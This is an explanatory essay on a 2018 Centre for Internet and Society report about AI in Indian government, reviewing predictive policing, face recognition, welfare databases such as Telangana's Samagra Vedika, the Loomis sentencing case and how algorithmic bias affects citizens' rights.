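# Elonnai Hickok on AI in Indian government services and public-sector decision-making

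## What did Hickok and her co-authors study, and how?

*Artificial Intelligence in the Governance Sector in India* is a research report on how Indian police forces, ministries, state governments and armed forces were using artificial intelligence (AI) in 2018, or planned to use it, and how this could affect the people they govern. Arindrajit Basu and Elonnai Hickok (2018) wrote it for the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian research organisation, which posted it on 14 September 2018.

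Hickok was then the chief operating officer of CIS and led its work on privacy, surveillance and cyber security, according to *Elonnai Hickok*, a speaker biography from a 2018 privacy conference. In 2022 she joined the staff of the Global Network Initiative, where technology companies, civil-society groups, academics and investors work together on human rights online. She was its managing director by 2025, when it published *Interview with GNI Managing Director Elonnai Hickok*.

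For the 2018 report, Shweta Mohandas and Anamika Kundu mapped the companies, agencies and funders involved, and Amber Sinha, Pranav M B and Vishnu Ramachandran edited the text. Basu and Hickok share the byline for the whole report, so readers can't tell which of them originated which arguments. Every page is marked "working draft", and some passages are unpolished.

### The setting, and the papers around it

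Two Indian government bodies produced roadmaps for AI in 2018. An AI Task Force under the Ministry of Commerce and Industry produced one, and NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, produced the other in June as a discussion paper on a national strategy. Basu and Hickok point out that neither roadmap took a clear position on regulation.

India had no general data protection statute, although the Supreme Court had recognised privacy as a fundamental right in the *Puttaswamy* case. The closest equivalent, section 43A of the Information Technology Act, did not cover the public sector. A privacy bill drafted by a committee under the former judge B. N. Srikrishna would have let the government process personal data without consent for any "function of state". Public bodies were therefore planning software that runs on citizens' data before Parliament had set rules for how they could use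 that data.

CIS had been working on this ground for some time, and Hickok's name is on most of what it published:

- *Big Data in Governance in India*, which Hickok edited with Sumandro Chattapadhyay and Sunil Abraham, came out in May 2016, according to Abraham's page on the study. Its five cases were predictive policing (using past crime data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved), the biometric identity number Aadhaar, credit scoring, smart meters and transport systems. The purpose, as the Centre for Internet and Society described it, was to find the opportunities and harms of big data and to recommend policy.
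- In *Artificial Intelligence in the Healthcare Industry in India* (2018), Yesha Paul, Hickok, Sinha and Udbhav Tiwari mapped who was building and using medical AI, and which rules applied to it.
- *AI in Banking and Finance*, by Goudarzi, Hickok and Sinha, covered the financial sector for the same series.
- *AI and the Manufacturing and Services Industry in India*, by Jujjavarapu, Hickok and Sinha, did so for industry.
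- Hickok, Mohandas and Barooah wrote the CIS reply to the AI Task Force, assessing the first government roadmap.
- Hickok and eight colleagues wrote the reply to NITI Aayog, in which they argued that outsiders must be able to audit any AI used for governance.
- *AI in India: A Policy Agenda* (2018), by Sinha, Hickok and Basu, turned the sector studies into recommendations for the government.

The governance report is the fourth of the sector studies. The Policy Agenda, which contains the recommendations, came out nine days before it, on 5 September, according to the Centre for Internet and Society's author page for Hickok.

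### Why government is a special case

Government needed a study of its own, even though a bank's software can also seriously harm people, because Part III of India's Constitution sets out fundamental rights that bind the state. Article 14 guarantees equality, Article 19 guarantees freedoms such as speech, and Article 21 protects life and personal liberty.

Article 21 is the source of what Indian lawyers call due process, although the Constitution never uses that phrase. It allows the state to take away life or liberty only under a procedure laid down by law. In *Maneka Gandhi v Union of India* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this procedure must be "fair, just and reasonable" and cannot be "fanciful, oppressive or arbitrary". So someone detained by the state can ask a court whether a law permitted the detention and whether the steps that led to it were fair.

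Building on this, Basu and Hickok argue that a government body is bound by all of these rights whenever it performs a "public function", and by statutory ones such as the right to information. But Indian courts had not settled how far one private party can hold another to fundamental rights (lawyers call this their horizontal application), and Basu and Hickok describe the case law as "fractured at best". A private hospital chain or factory that uses AI may therefore have fewer obligations to the people it affects than a police station using the same program.

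In the 2019 essay *We need a better AI vision*, Basu explained that a citizen can take the state directly to court for breaching a fundamental right. For discrimination by companies, Basu looked to new legislation that would make them follow constitutional standards.

Private developers were building most of the systems that the CIS team found, in partnership with government or under contract to it, and the developer usually owns the source code. Basu and Hickok hold the government responsible wherever it helped develop or deploy a system. This seems right because a police force is part of the state no matter who wrote its software. But they concede that the developer's own obligations remain unclear. The developer may know most about how the system works, so a citizen could have a valid claim against a police department that cannot explain its own tool.

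### What counted as AI

Paul and colleagues report that a CIS literature review in December 2017 found no single definition of AI. For the governance study, Basu and Hickok adopted a working definition of AI as a "dynamic learning system" that people can use to make decisions, which distinguishes it from software that only carries out automated tasks. Their rule of thumb for hard cases is that AI replaces the brain and automation replaces the muscles. They count a tool as automation if it carries out a repetitive task or makes a repetitive decision.

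Basu later wrote that the team had "ducked this hurdle" by defining AI through its function. At a roundtable that the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) held in March 2018, several participants wanted to agree on how algorithms, machine learning, automation and AI differ before discussing regulation. According to CIS's account of the day, one of them doubted that the programs used in securities markets were truly AI, since they mostly did statistics.

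The CIS definition's clause about repetitive decisions is a problem because it excludes software that can affect the same rights as AI. Suppose a state government writes a program that removes a family from the list for subsidised grain whenever its recorded income passes a threshold. The program learns nothing and repeats the same decision, so by the brain-and-muscles test it is automation and falls outside the study. But a family that loses its grain this way has as strong a claim to equal treatment and a fair procedure as it would if a neural network had made the decision, because its rights under Articles 14 and 21 don't depend on whether the software was trained or written by hand.

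(Basu and Hickok do name denial of services as a concern when AI delivers government services. It gets part of one sentence, and welfare has no heading of its own in the study.)

Basu defended the definition on the grounds that it captures the problems peculiar to handing some human decision-making over to a machine. A learning system can be a black box: the people it affects cannot see or explain how it gets from input to output, whereas someone with access to a written rule can at least read it. That is a decent reason to study learning systems separately, but a weaker reason to leave simpler ones out of a study of what government software does to citizens' rights.

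The authors did not apply the test strictly. Their survey includes a bomb-disposal robot that a soldier steers by remote control and a set of remotely controlled street lights in Pune, so a system's inclusion doesn't prove that anyone had checked whether it learns.

### Five sub-sectors

Basu and Hickok divided governance into law enforcement, education, defence, the discharge of government functions, and judicial decision-making. "Discharge of government functions" is a catch-all category that includes citizens' dealings with the administration, advice to farmers and the sorting of official documents.

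Hickok and her co-authors give three reasons for choosing these five areas. First, each area faces institutional or procedural obstacles to efficiency, which had already led other countries to use algorithms there and had prompted early efforts in India. Second, the areas cover a broad range of government work and are at different stages of adopting AI. Third, they raise different ethical problems and so need different kinds of regulation. The third reason matters most in the rest of the work, because Basu and Hickok reject any single rule for all public uses of AI. For example, forecasting the best sowing date requires different safeguards against error than forecasting who will commit a crime.

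The fifth area is an odd fit because the authors found no indication that Indian courts were using AI to make judicial decisions in any form. The two Indian companies they list under that heading, CaseMine and LegitQuest, offer research tools for lawyers. The authors included the area because courts in the United States were already using software to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, and because they expected India to follow paths other countries had taken.

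That expectation shapes the whole study. Basu and Hickok say they gave more space to foreign uses of AI than the other CIS sector studies, so that India could learn from other countries' mistakes and have a regulatory model ready in time. This makes sense for a country that has deployed little AI. The drawback is that much of the evidence of harm comes from American policing and sentencing, and readers have to judge how well it applies to Indian institutions.

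### Where the evidence came from

For the Indian uses of AI, Basu and Hickok relied on press releases, media briefings and newspaper articles, and said they hoped to add first-hand information from the people involved. Mohandas and Kundu used company websites, news reports and conferences to sort organisations into developers, government bodies, users, funders, and research and industry bodies. They used Google Scholar to find academic work. The authors call the result a snapshot and do not claim it is complete.

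Police forces and vendors announce projects early, and a press release records only what someone intended, or wanted others to believe, on the day it went out. A researcher who relies on one needs some way to find out what happened next. The draft, published in September 2018, still includes a forecast that predictive policing would be available in five states by March 2018. The forecast came from a year-old newspaper article, and the draft does not state whether any of the five states had the software.

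The annex has the same problem, and would mislead anyone who took it as a list of working systems. It lists sixteen organisations as "Users" (the main text says fifteen), but the entries for at least seven of them describe something that had not yet happened. The civil aviation ministry was "planning to install" facial recognition at airports, a district in Assam had plans to use it, and the Telangana police had plans for a robot. Basu and Hickok do say plainly that in most cases AI in Indian governance was "on the horizon".

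Some of the paper's counts are also inconsistent. The authors report thirty-eight developers in one sentence and thirty-five in the next. They probably meant thirty-five, the number of entries in the annex, though two of those entries are for IBM. They count twenty-five government initiatives, but then refer to six state and twenty national ones, which makes twenty-six. They also class Innefu Labs as an international company, although the headline of the news story they cite is about the start-up's "desi" (Indian) success and its hopes of expanding abroad. Such errors are to be expected in a working draft and don't affect the legal argument, but they make the totals unsafe to quote.

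For CIS's health study, Paul and colleagues used interviews as well as published material, and took their division of medical AI into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive uses from one interview. They also listed their search terms so that another researcher could repeat the search. The governance study lists no search terms, and its stated sources for the mapping don't include interviews. Police and defence officials are presumably harder to interview than doctors, which may fully explain the lack of interviews.

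Basu and Hickok thank participants at two meetings for improving the report. The first was a roundtable in New Delhi on 16 March 2018, with people from universities, civil society, law, finance and government. Sinha opened it by presenting the definition, the five areas and the findings so far, so the study had already taken shape. According to the Centre for Internet and Society's record, participants disagreed over whether regulation should start from harms or from rights. Many wanted a human involved wherever AI prescribes an action, but were content to let it work alone when it only describes patterns in data. The second meeting was an informal session on 27 June at The Fifth Elephant, a technology conference. Basu and Hickok don't say what that session changed in the report.

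Participants at the March meeting said that, contrary to media reports, India's defence establishment was extremely cautious about autonomous weapons and did not yet trust the autonomous technology from the government's own robotics laboratory enough to deploy it. Basu and Hickok used this in their discussion of trust. They had no comparable check on newspaper reports about the police systems, which raise the most serious questions about citizens' rights.

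## Where was the Indian government using AI in 2018, and what became of those uses?

Most of the AI projects that Basu and Hickok found in Indian government in 2018 were plans, pilots or signed agreements. Progress varied widely between states. Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka seemed to be ahead, mainly in education and agriculture, and private firms were building most of the technology. Even these two states had modest results. Karnataka's education example was EkStep, a learning platform that had reportedly reached more than 10,000 of the state's government schools by 2016. Basu and Hickok thought such a project "would certainly benefit from using Artificial Intelligence", which suggests it wasn't using much. In defence, where they saw the clearest plans for autonomous systems, many projects were also at an early or pilot stage.

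By 2026 government bodies were running far more, especially in the police, though much of the evidence still comes from announcements.

### Policing

Basu and Hickok give the most detail on Delhi's Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System, or CMAPS. The city's police began developing it with India's space agency, ISRO, in 2015, according to SFLC.in's *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*, an account by an Indian legal group that works on digital rights. It works roughly like this:

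1. People ring the police emergency line, Dial 100, and the software takes in the records of those calls. It also draws on the national crime records network and on older crime data.
2. The software places the incidents on a map, using ISRO's satellite imagery.
3. A clustering algorithm looks for incidents that lie close together and marks each dense patch as a hotspot, a small area where the police should expect more crime.
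4. The police map crime every 15 days. Joint commissioners write up the results and pass them to special commissioners, who send them on to the police chiefs. The force can then send officers to the hotspots.

Clustering describes only past crime. A street might become a hotspot because it produced ten burglary calls in a fortnight. Using the map to predict crime requires the assumption that crime will probably happen where it has already happened, as Amber Sinha explains in the Centre for Internet and Society's big data case studies. Sinha contrasts clustering with regression, where an analyst fits an equation that relates burglary to other things, such as the number of empty homes, reports of vandalism and recent convictions. A regression could in principle flag a street that has never had a burglary.

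Delhi's police analysed their data in three ways. For a "crime forecast", they tried to identify gangs in particular areas, using a project that combined a dozen crime databases. "Neighbourhood analysis" was the hotspot clustering. In "proximity analysis", they looked at the people who had been within a certain distance of a crime, including victims and witnesses, and at what had changed there just before or after it. This sounds more like detective work than forecasting. Basu and Hickok call the gang forecasts "real-time" but don't explain how that fits with a map that the police drew once a fortnight.

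Delhi has kept using CMAPS, though this is not evidence that the system reduces crime. In *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation, two advocacy groups, report that the city has used it for almost a decade and that no independent body monitors whether such systems are effective or fair. In 2018, Basu and Hickok had found no assessment of how criminals in India respond to predictive policing.

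Police in two states were trying out face-matching apps. In Punjab, an officer could photograph a suspect with a phone. The Punjab Artificial Intelligence System compared the photo with pictures from digitised criminal records and sent back any criminal history within minutes. Rajasthan's police commissioned a pilot of a similar app, ABHED, in 2017 to register and track criminals and to search for missing people. The start-up Staqu worked on both.

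This is the part of the 2018 survey that has grown most clearly:

- Telangana's police launched an app called TSCOP in 2018. SFLC.in reports that officers on patrol can use it to photograph people and check their faces against national and state databases.
- The Delhi High Court authorised the city's police to use face recognition in 2018 to trace missing children, and the police later used it on crowds at protests. They were using it on camera footage in 2026, as Pillai, in *Smart Policing*, reported that September.
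- Parthasarathy, Ravindran and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, list police systems in Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh as well as Delhi and Punjab. Their source for Punjab dates from 2018, so it can't settle whether that app is still running.

The Ministry of Home Affairs invited bids in 2019 for a national version, which would search the image databases of all the state forces. SFLC.in describes the system's current status as unknown.

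Face matching and crime forecasting both need records to search. The central government's answer was the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), a database intended to join about 15,000 police stations. It missed its original 2012 deadline, and Basu and Hickok date its completion to August 2017. Sinha's case study shows why it took so long. Policing in India belongs to the states, many of which had stalled for lack of money, and the core software was full of errors and prone to crashing. In November 2015 only 78% of stations were entering all their first information reports (the document that opens a criminal case) through the software. Most states were still digitising old records, and Sinha called the turn to predictive policing "odd" in those circumstances. (The case studies' stated date of May 2016 must be too early for the final text, which cites a central bank circular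 from July of that year.)

So there was already good reason to doubt the forecast that five states would have predictive policing by March 2018. The five were Kerala, Odisha, Maharashtra, Haryana and Tripura, and every other state was supposed to follow by the end of that year. Here is what the five have more recently:

- **Odisha** comes closest. Police in the city of Rourkela have announced Project SHIELD, which includes a database of habitual offenders and an algorithm for predicting suspects.
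- **Maharashtra** has set up a body called MARVEL to build AI tools for the police, and has launched a cybercrime tool with Microsoft. In 2017 one of its cyber-police chiefs had promised "strong leads" on criminals' intent before a crime took place.
- **Haryana** announced an AI task force only on 31 August 2026. Pillai reports that the police are working on software to follow money through suspicious transactions.
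- **Kerala** has a body called Cyberdome, which uses AI against cybercrime.
- **Tripura** has no predictive system that either SFLC.in or the two advocacy groups mention.

The forecast that predictive policing would cover the whole country by the end of 2018 was wrong. Eight years later, the only clear match among the five states is a suspect-prediction tool in one city in Odisha. Tracing money after a fraud is investigation rather than prediction, and SFLC.in also separates predictive tools from those that help police examine a crime already committed. However, SFLC.in counts AI cameras and number-plate readers as part of predictive policing. Kerala and Haryana would qualify under that definition because both have number-plate readers, but the definition is so broad that the forecast could hardly fail.

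Meanwhile, states that were not on the list have started AI policing projects. Andhra Pradesh launched a pilot called AI4AP Police in three districts. In Hyderabad, the capital of Telangana, police are fitting out the Panjagutta station with AI. IANS's *Hyderabad's Panjagutta to become India's first AI-powered police station* (2026) describes the project as a pilot for the whole range of police services. Police plan to connect computer vision, voice technology and investigation tools to their database and the city's cameras. Telangana's police had reportedly put up 30,000 cameras by the time of the 2018 survey. Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad Police Stations To Turn Smart With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the project will start in December 2026 with five AI features.

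Some newer tools are unlike any in that survey. Maharashtra's chief minister has announced software, developed with the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, that analyses people's speech to pick out suspected illegal immigrants from Bangladesh. The chief minister said it was 60% accurate and promised 100% accuracy within months.

Senior police officials are enthusiastic about AI. At a government conference in July 2026, Gopesh Agrawal of the national police research bureau credited it with lower crime rates and quicker emergency responses, according to IANS's *AI is transforming policing from reactive to preventive, say experts* (2026). Quicker responses are plausible and fairly easy to measure. Testing the claim about crime rates requires a comparison with similar places that don't use the tools, and nobody seems to have published one for India.

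### Welfare and administration

The most ambitious civilian projects in the 2018 survey were in Andhra Pradesh, where the state government worked with Microsoft on an app called Kaizala. It collected citizens' feedback from social media accounts and linked it to their mobile numbers so that officials could verify its source. Software then sent this feedback, along with messages from the state's older web portals, to the right department. The app also sent notices. Owners of ration shops, which supply subsidised food, received a warning if they had not handed out enough by a set time. The ration example comes from Microsoft, which had an interest in publicising it, and a warning triggered by a missed deadline is automation rather than AI by the survey's own test.

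The same state planned to combine several databases and run them through Microsoft's machine-learning platform, so that schools could follow each child's progress and prevent dropouts. The central government's National Informatics Centre was piloting software to assess the condition of toilets built under the Clean India campaign. Through another Microsoft project, farmers were receiving text messages about the best date to sow.

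It is unclear what became of these projects. The 2026 overview by the two advocacy groups mentions none of them, but it covers harm to minorities and marginalised people, so it would leave out a toilet-inspection tool that had worked for years without incident.

None of these systems decides who is entitled to a benefit, although the Indian government was already using Aadhaar to control access to benefits. The CIS case studies help fill the 2018 survey's gap on welfare eligibility. Sinha reports that 1.03 billion people had enrolled in Aadhaar and explains the two processes that made it important to welfare.

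The first is authentication. A person gives an Aadhaar number and a fingerprint or iris scan, and a central database compares the scan with the one on file and returns a yes or no. The second, "seeding", is less visible and probably more important. A department that runs a benefit scheme might hold a list with each claimant's village, application number and scheme. Staff add everyone's Aadhaar number, either by collecting the numbers door to door or by using software to match names and details against another database. Once two departments have done this, they can join their lists, because the same number identifies the same person in both.

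Joined lists can reveal that someone is drawing the same benefit in two districts. They also let the state build what Sinha calls a "360 degree profile" of a citizen, from birth certificate to pension. Sinha warned that poor cameras and failed scans would harm people who depend on rations. The study also cites an estimate that, in a population of 1.2 billion, as many as one person in 121, or about ten million people, could have biometrics that match somebody else's.

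States have since built databases of the kind anticipated in the seeding study. Telangana's Samagra Vedika and Haryana's Parivar Pehchan Patra combine records from across government, and officials use them to check who qualifies for food rations or pensions. State databases of this kind can hold details of a family's income, land, education and health. Unlike much of what Basu and Hickok described, these systems are in operation, and investigators have documented wrongful refusals in both states.

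Since July 2025 the Ministry of Women and Child Development has also required face recognition for the take-home rations it provides to pregnant women, new mothers, infants and adolescent girls. To register, a woman needs a one-time code sent to the mobile number linked to her Aadhaar record, and that number may belong to a male relative. Sinha had noticed a similar problem in the CIS study of credit scoring, where lenders judged applicants by their phone data even though Indian families often share phones or hand them down.

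Parthasarathy and colleagues add that Telangana uses face recognition to authenticate pensioners, and that the national school board uses it to give students access to their academic records. In 2018 the civil aviation ministry was only planning face recognition at airports, but it is now in use at selected airports as DigiYatra.

Elections are a newer area that the 2018 survey of uses did not cover. In 2025 Bihar's election commission introduced a voting app for municipal elections that used face recognition to confirm voters' identities. During a recent revision of the electoral rolls, the national Election Commission introduced software that compares voters' details with rolls from 2002 to 2004. It flags voters whose details don't match or whose ages seem implausible given those of their claimed parents. Officials have admitted that errors in digitising and translating records contributed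 to the notices that voters in West Bengal received. The software may only follow simple rules, in which case it would not be AI in the CIS sense.

### Smart cities

The central government's Smart Cities Mission, a programme to modernise about a hundred cities, gave officials a reason to put sensors and cameras in public places. The leading proposal in the 2018 survey was Suraksha Mitra, from the women's ministry, which would use AI to spot unusual movements in camera footage to make streets safer for women. Best Group, a private contractor, had joined with the Israeli firm Cortica to analyse footage from streets, bus stops and train stations. Pune was using, or at least testing, AI to save energy on street lighting.

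In its strategy paper, NITI Aayog proposed going further, with sophisticated surveillance in smart cities and software to monitor social media, so that the authorities could follow people's movements online and offline. In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues replied that this was "at variance with constitutional standards of due process" and with the principle that police need reasonable grounds to suspect someone. They accepted that NITI Aayog had recognised the effect on privacy, but criticised it for not insisting that such surveillance be lawful and consistent with international human rights norms.

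In 2018, the government launched the Safe City Project to protect women and children in eight of the largest cities, including Delhi, Mumbai and Bengaluru. The project began with ordinary cameras, and cities later added software that scans live footage and raises alerts. Lucknow has more than a thousand AI cameras designed to detect signs of distress, such as a wave for help.

Counts of installed cameras overstate what the police can see. In answer to a freedom-of-information request, Delhi's police told the newspaper Patriot in 2025 that the city had 19,431 cameras, 10,000 of them from the Safe City Project. Patriot found that many were not working, particularly the Safe City ones. Police at the Rath Yatra festival in Odisha had an AI control centre to manage the crowd. After a fatal stampede there, investigators found that only 123 of 275 cameras had been working.

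Smart electricity meters also produced data about city life. In her CIS case study on the meters, Vidushi Marda explains that they record consumption at short intervals and that each appliance leaves a recognisable pattern in the readings. Someone with the data can work out when a household sleeps, showers or cooks, and perhaps which television programme it is watching. The government hoped to have a smart meter in every home by 2021–22. As with predictive policing, the deals on record when Marda wrote were much smaller than the ambition. Assam's contract with Ericsson, for example, was for 15,000 meters over three years.

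The transport study, by Vanya Rakesh, covers systems that were already in use. Bengaluru's bus company had spent 79 crore rupees (790 million) on a system for its fleet of 6,404 buses. Tracking units reported each bus's position, and ticket machines recorded where passengers bought their tickets. Planners could use this data to put more buses where people need them. But the company's app also asked for access to passengers' photos, files and call information, and the company had no privacy policy. Rakesh found no clear plan for using the data, even though collection had begun.

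By the mid-2020s cities were tracking private vehicles as well. In August 2021 the central government issued rules that recognise automatic number-plate readers as a way to enforce traffic law. SFLC.in reports that Bengaluru uses past violations and movement patterns to decide which roads to target, and that Telangana connects its readers to a central control room that can immediately alert police to a flagged vehicle and trace where it has been.

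## What dangers did the authors see for citizens' rights?

Few of the systems in the 2018 survey had run long enough to harm anyone, so Basu and Hickok argued mainly from constitutional law and American experience. Their four main arguments were about accountability, due process, discrimination and privacy. Evidence on all four has since emerged in India, and the most detailed is about food rations.

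### Accountability

The state is responsible for the software it uses, but a private developer usually has the code and the knowledge of how it works. Basu and Hickok add that anyone affected by a state decision must be able to challenge it in court, and that sometimes even the developer can't explain how a learning system reached a result. So a citizen may have a good claim but no practical way to pursue it, because she can't show a judge what went wrong.

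Basu and Hickok take their test for state control from *Pradeep Kumar Biswas* (2002), where the Supreme Court asked whether the government controlled a research institute financially, functionally and administratively. That test suits a public institute better than a software company with many customers, and it probably doesn't cover a firm that sells the police a program and keeps the code.

In this argument, secrecy is also the main obstacle to a remedy, but Telangana's experience suggests there are others. Samagra Vedika, the state's system for checking welfare claims, uses up to 30 government databases. Names and addresses vary between them, so the software uses machine learning to estimate which records belong to the same person. If a close enough match shows that a family owns a car, for example, the software marks them as ineligible for subsidised food.

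The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living. The software confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. With a charity's help, Bee traced the car to its real owner. Officials accepted that the software was wrong but turned her down again, saying her family earned too much. The investigators found that this was untrue. In January 2024 she was still waiting, more than seven years after losing her card.

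Bee could prove the mistake without the source code, though proving it didn't help her. The code's secrecy is a bigger obstacle for anyone trying to find out how many other families the software has mismatched. When the investigators requested the code and data formats under the Right to Information Act, the state refused because the developer, Posidex Technologies, had "rights over" them.

The activist S. Q. Masood challenged Telangana's cancellation of ration cards, but the Telangana High Court refused to hear the petition. In the Supreme Court, his lawyer argued that the state had cancelled cards on the basis of an algorithm without giving people a hearing, according to Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*. The judges said the state should have been more cautious. In April 2022 they ordered field checks of all 1.9 million cards the state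 had cancelled since 2016.

The state received 491,899 applications for a check. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The Pulitzer Center investigators conclude that the state had wrongly rejected at least that share of the cards. But 7.5% is the success rate among processed applications, and it may not hold for all 1.9 million. Applicants may have had better cases than average, while other eligible families may have moved away or given up. Some cancellations may also have had nothing to do with the software. Still, more than 15,000 applications succeeded only after a court ordered officials to check. The state had earlier said it attributed a car or house to the wrong person in under 5% of cases and had corrected most of those errors.

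David Nolan of Amnesty International told the investigators that a government has to justify the cost of a system like this by finding enough false claims. A setting that catches more false claims will also exclude more eligible families, so more such errors can be expected. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that by January 2024 Telangana was using the same software to vet applications for new cards. The Reporters' Collective's *AI series* reported that Haryana's family database wrongly listed thousands of people as dead and they lost their pensions.

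Delhi's police have also cited intellectual property as grounds for refusing to release information about their face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Delhi police criticized by watchdog over patently incorrect replies on biometric technology*.

### Transparency and due process

Basu and Hickok use *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case, to show how a court might deal with secret software. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a program that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. Based on Loomis's criminal file and an interview, COMPAS rated him high on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores among the reasons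 for ruling out probation and gave Loomis two consecutive sentences totaling six years in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis raised three objections:

1. **Accuracy.** He had a right to accurate information at sentencing, but he couldn't test the score because the developer, Northpointe, treats its method as a trade secret. The court replied that he had seen his scores and could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with them.
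2. **Individual treatment.** COMPAS compares a defendant with a group of similar people and can't say how likely that particular person is to reoffend. The court agreed that this would raise a due process problem if the score decided the matter, but found that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.
3. **Gender.** COMPAS takes gender into account, though the parties couldn't agree how, because the method was secret. The court held that this made the predictions more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. He had not brought an equal protection claim, which might have been harder to answer.

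Basu and Hickok get the outline of the Loomis case right but some details wrong. They write that secrecy kept Loomis from "accessing his scores", but he had the scores and lacked the method behind them. They also write that the court said he could check the algorithm's accuracy, but it said only that he could check the facts fed into it.

More seriously, they mistakenly claim that the court "noted four crucial transparency requirements". These cover the inputs, how the algorithm weighs them, whether factors such as race, gender or economic status could become variables, and the designers' assumptions. The judgment contains no such list. The court instead required a written warning to the sentencing judge with every COMPAS score. The warning must explain that the company withholds its weightings, that scores describe groups, and that some studies question whether the program disproportionately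 rates minority offenders as high-risk. It must add that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population and that its developer did not intend it for sentencing. The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

The actual judgment supports Basu and Hickok's worry better than their summary does. A court that had demanded disclosure would be reassuring. The Wisconsin court let the sentence stand although, as Justice Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion, the judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. (The sentencing judge did say that the sentence would have been the same without the score.)

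In India the equivalent claim would rest on Article 21 of the Constitution, which requires a fair procedure. If the police or a court use software to help decide whether to take away someone's liberty, the software becomes part of the procedure, and nobody can show that a hidden procedure is fair. Basu and Hickok therefore think that secrecy in predictive policing may be unconstitutional, whereas a pupil could use ordinary civil claims or information requests to challenge a secret program that sets lessons. They add that Indian judges have no uniform sentencing guidelines, so sentencing software would learn from inconsistent decisions.

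This works well for a risk score in a courtroom but less well for a hotspot map, because using a map to decide where to send officers doesn't take away anyone's liberty. The constitutional problem begins when an officer stops somebody on the street, since a prediction that crime is likely there is no reason to suspect that particular person. Basu and Hickok name "reasonable suspicion" as the issue in predictive policing but don't develop the point.

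The authors spend longer on an official's duty to exercise discretion. An official with discretion must consider each case, listen to the people concerned and stay willing to change a policy. One reason is that the affected person has a right to have their own case considered. The other, which the authors take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is that rule-makers cannot foresee all the facts or know in advance exactly what they will want in every situation. An official who simply adopts a program's answer lets its designers decide the case in advance.

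But the duty applies only where the law leaves a choice, and a fixed income limit for rations leaves very little. Human discretion also has a bad record. Jayesh Ranjan, the official in charge of Telangana's IT department, told the Pulitzer Center investigators that the old in-person checks were opaque, open to misuse and a cause of corruption. That is a fair objection to going back to the old system, but a weaker defence of the new one, under which officials could overrule Samagra Vedika if they gave reasons and evidence. The investigators found that officials often followed the software even when a family had proved its case, so people like Bee got little benefit from this discretion.

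### Discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a trait such as religion. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. Basu and Hickok credit the Delhi High Court with explicitly reading the concept of indirect discrimination into India's Constitution in *Madhu v Northern Railway* (2018). The phone code for take-home rations is a possible example, because it may go to a woman's male relative. This matters for software because a programmer can cause such harm without intending or knowing it.

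Basu and Hickok say bias can enter at three points. The first is the training data, as when developers train a language program on Western newspapers and then use it on people who speak differently. The second is processing, because a vague idea such as a person's "risk" has to become a number before a computer can handle it, and whoever chooses the number decides what to leave out. The third is when people interpret the output, especially if they have had little training.

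For India, the authors worry most about the training data, because police records undercount crime. When one case involves several offences, the National Crime Records Bureau counts only the "principal offence". They say that in a case of rape and murder, the murder could go uncounted. This seems backwards, since murder is normally the graver offence and the newspaper headline they cite refers to undercounting "all crimes including rape". Either way, software trained on these records would learn from incomplete data.

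Patrols can distort the records further. Basu and Hickok borrow a distinction from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* between crimes that victims usually report, such as assault, and crimes that police mostly find for themselves, such as possession of a small quantity of drugs. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that two areas each have 100 offences of the second kind, and that every patrol finds five:

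| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual offences | 100 | 100 |
| Patrols at the start | 6 | 4 |
| Offences recorded | 30 | 20 |
| Patrols after one moves to A | 7 | 3 |
| Offences recorded | 35 | 15 |

If the police share out their ten patrols according to the records, area A again gets 60% of them, or six. The false gap stays the same, and each new set of figures seems to confirm it. If they move one more patrol to the "worse" area, the gap widens to 35 recorded offences against 15, and they might count the five extra offences in A as proof that the move worked. Basu and Hickok make this criticism of PredPol, an American program whose supporters point to the extra crime that police detect in the areas it marks as high-risk.

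The example depends on patrols creating the records. Delhi's CMAPS also uses emergency calls, and sending an officer to a street doesn't make its residents report more burglaries. Part of the distortion in CMAPS would come from differences in who calls the police. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation, researchers who observed CMAPS between 2017 and 2019 found that its data reflected biases of caste, religion, gender and class and led to overpolicing of vulnerable groups' neighbourhoods.

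Face recognition is a good example of how people can misread a system's outputs. Delhi's police said they treat any match above 80% similarity as positive. National Herald's *Delhi police's 80% match of facial recognition to catch accused* first calls the 80% figure an accuracy rate and then explains that it isn't one. The figure measures how alike two photographs are, and two different people can look very alike. The police gave no reason for choosing 80%, and they classed weaker matches as "false positives" rather than negatives, according to Coda Story. The Internet Freedom Foundation took this to mean officers could still use the weaker matches if they found other evidence.

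A real accuracy figure is harder to find. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) reports that the systems that had worried the Delhi High Court were under 1% accurate in August 2019. If that rate counts missing children found, it may partly reflect how few of them were in the photographs searched. It doesn't measure how often the police accuse the wrong person.

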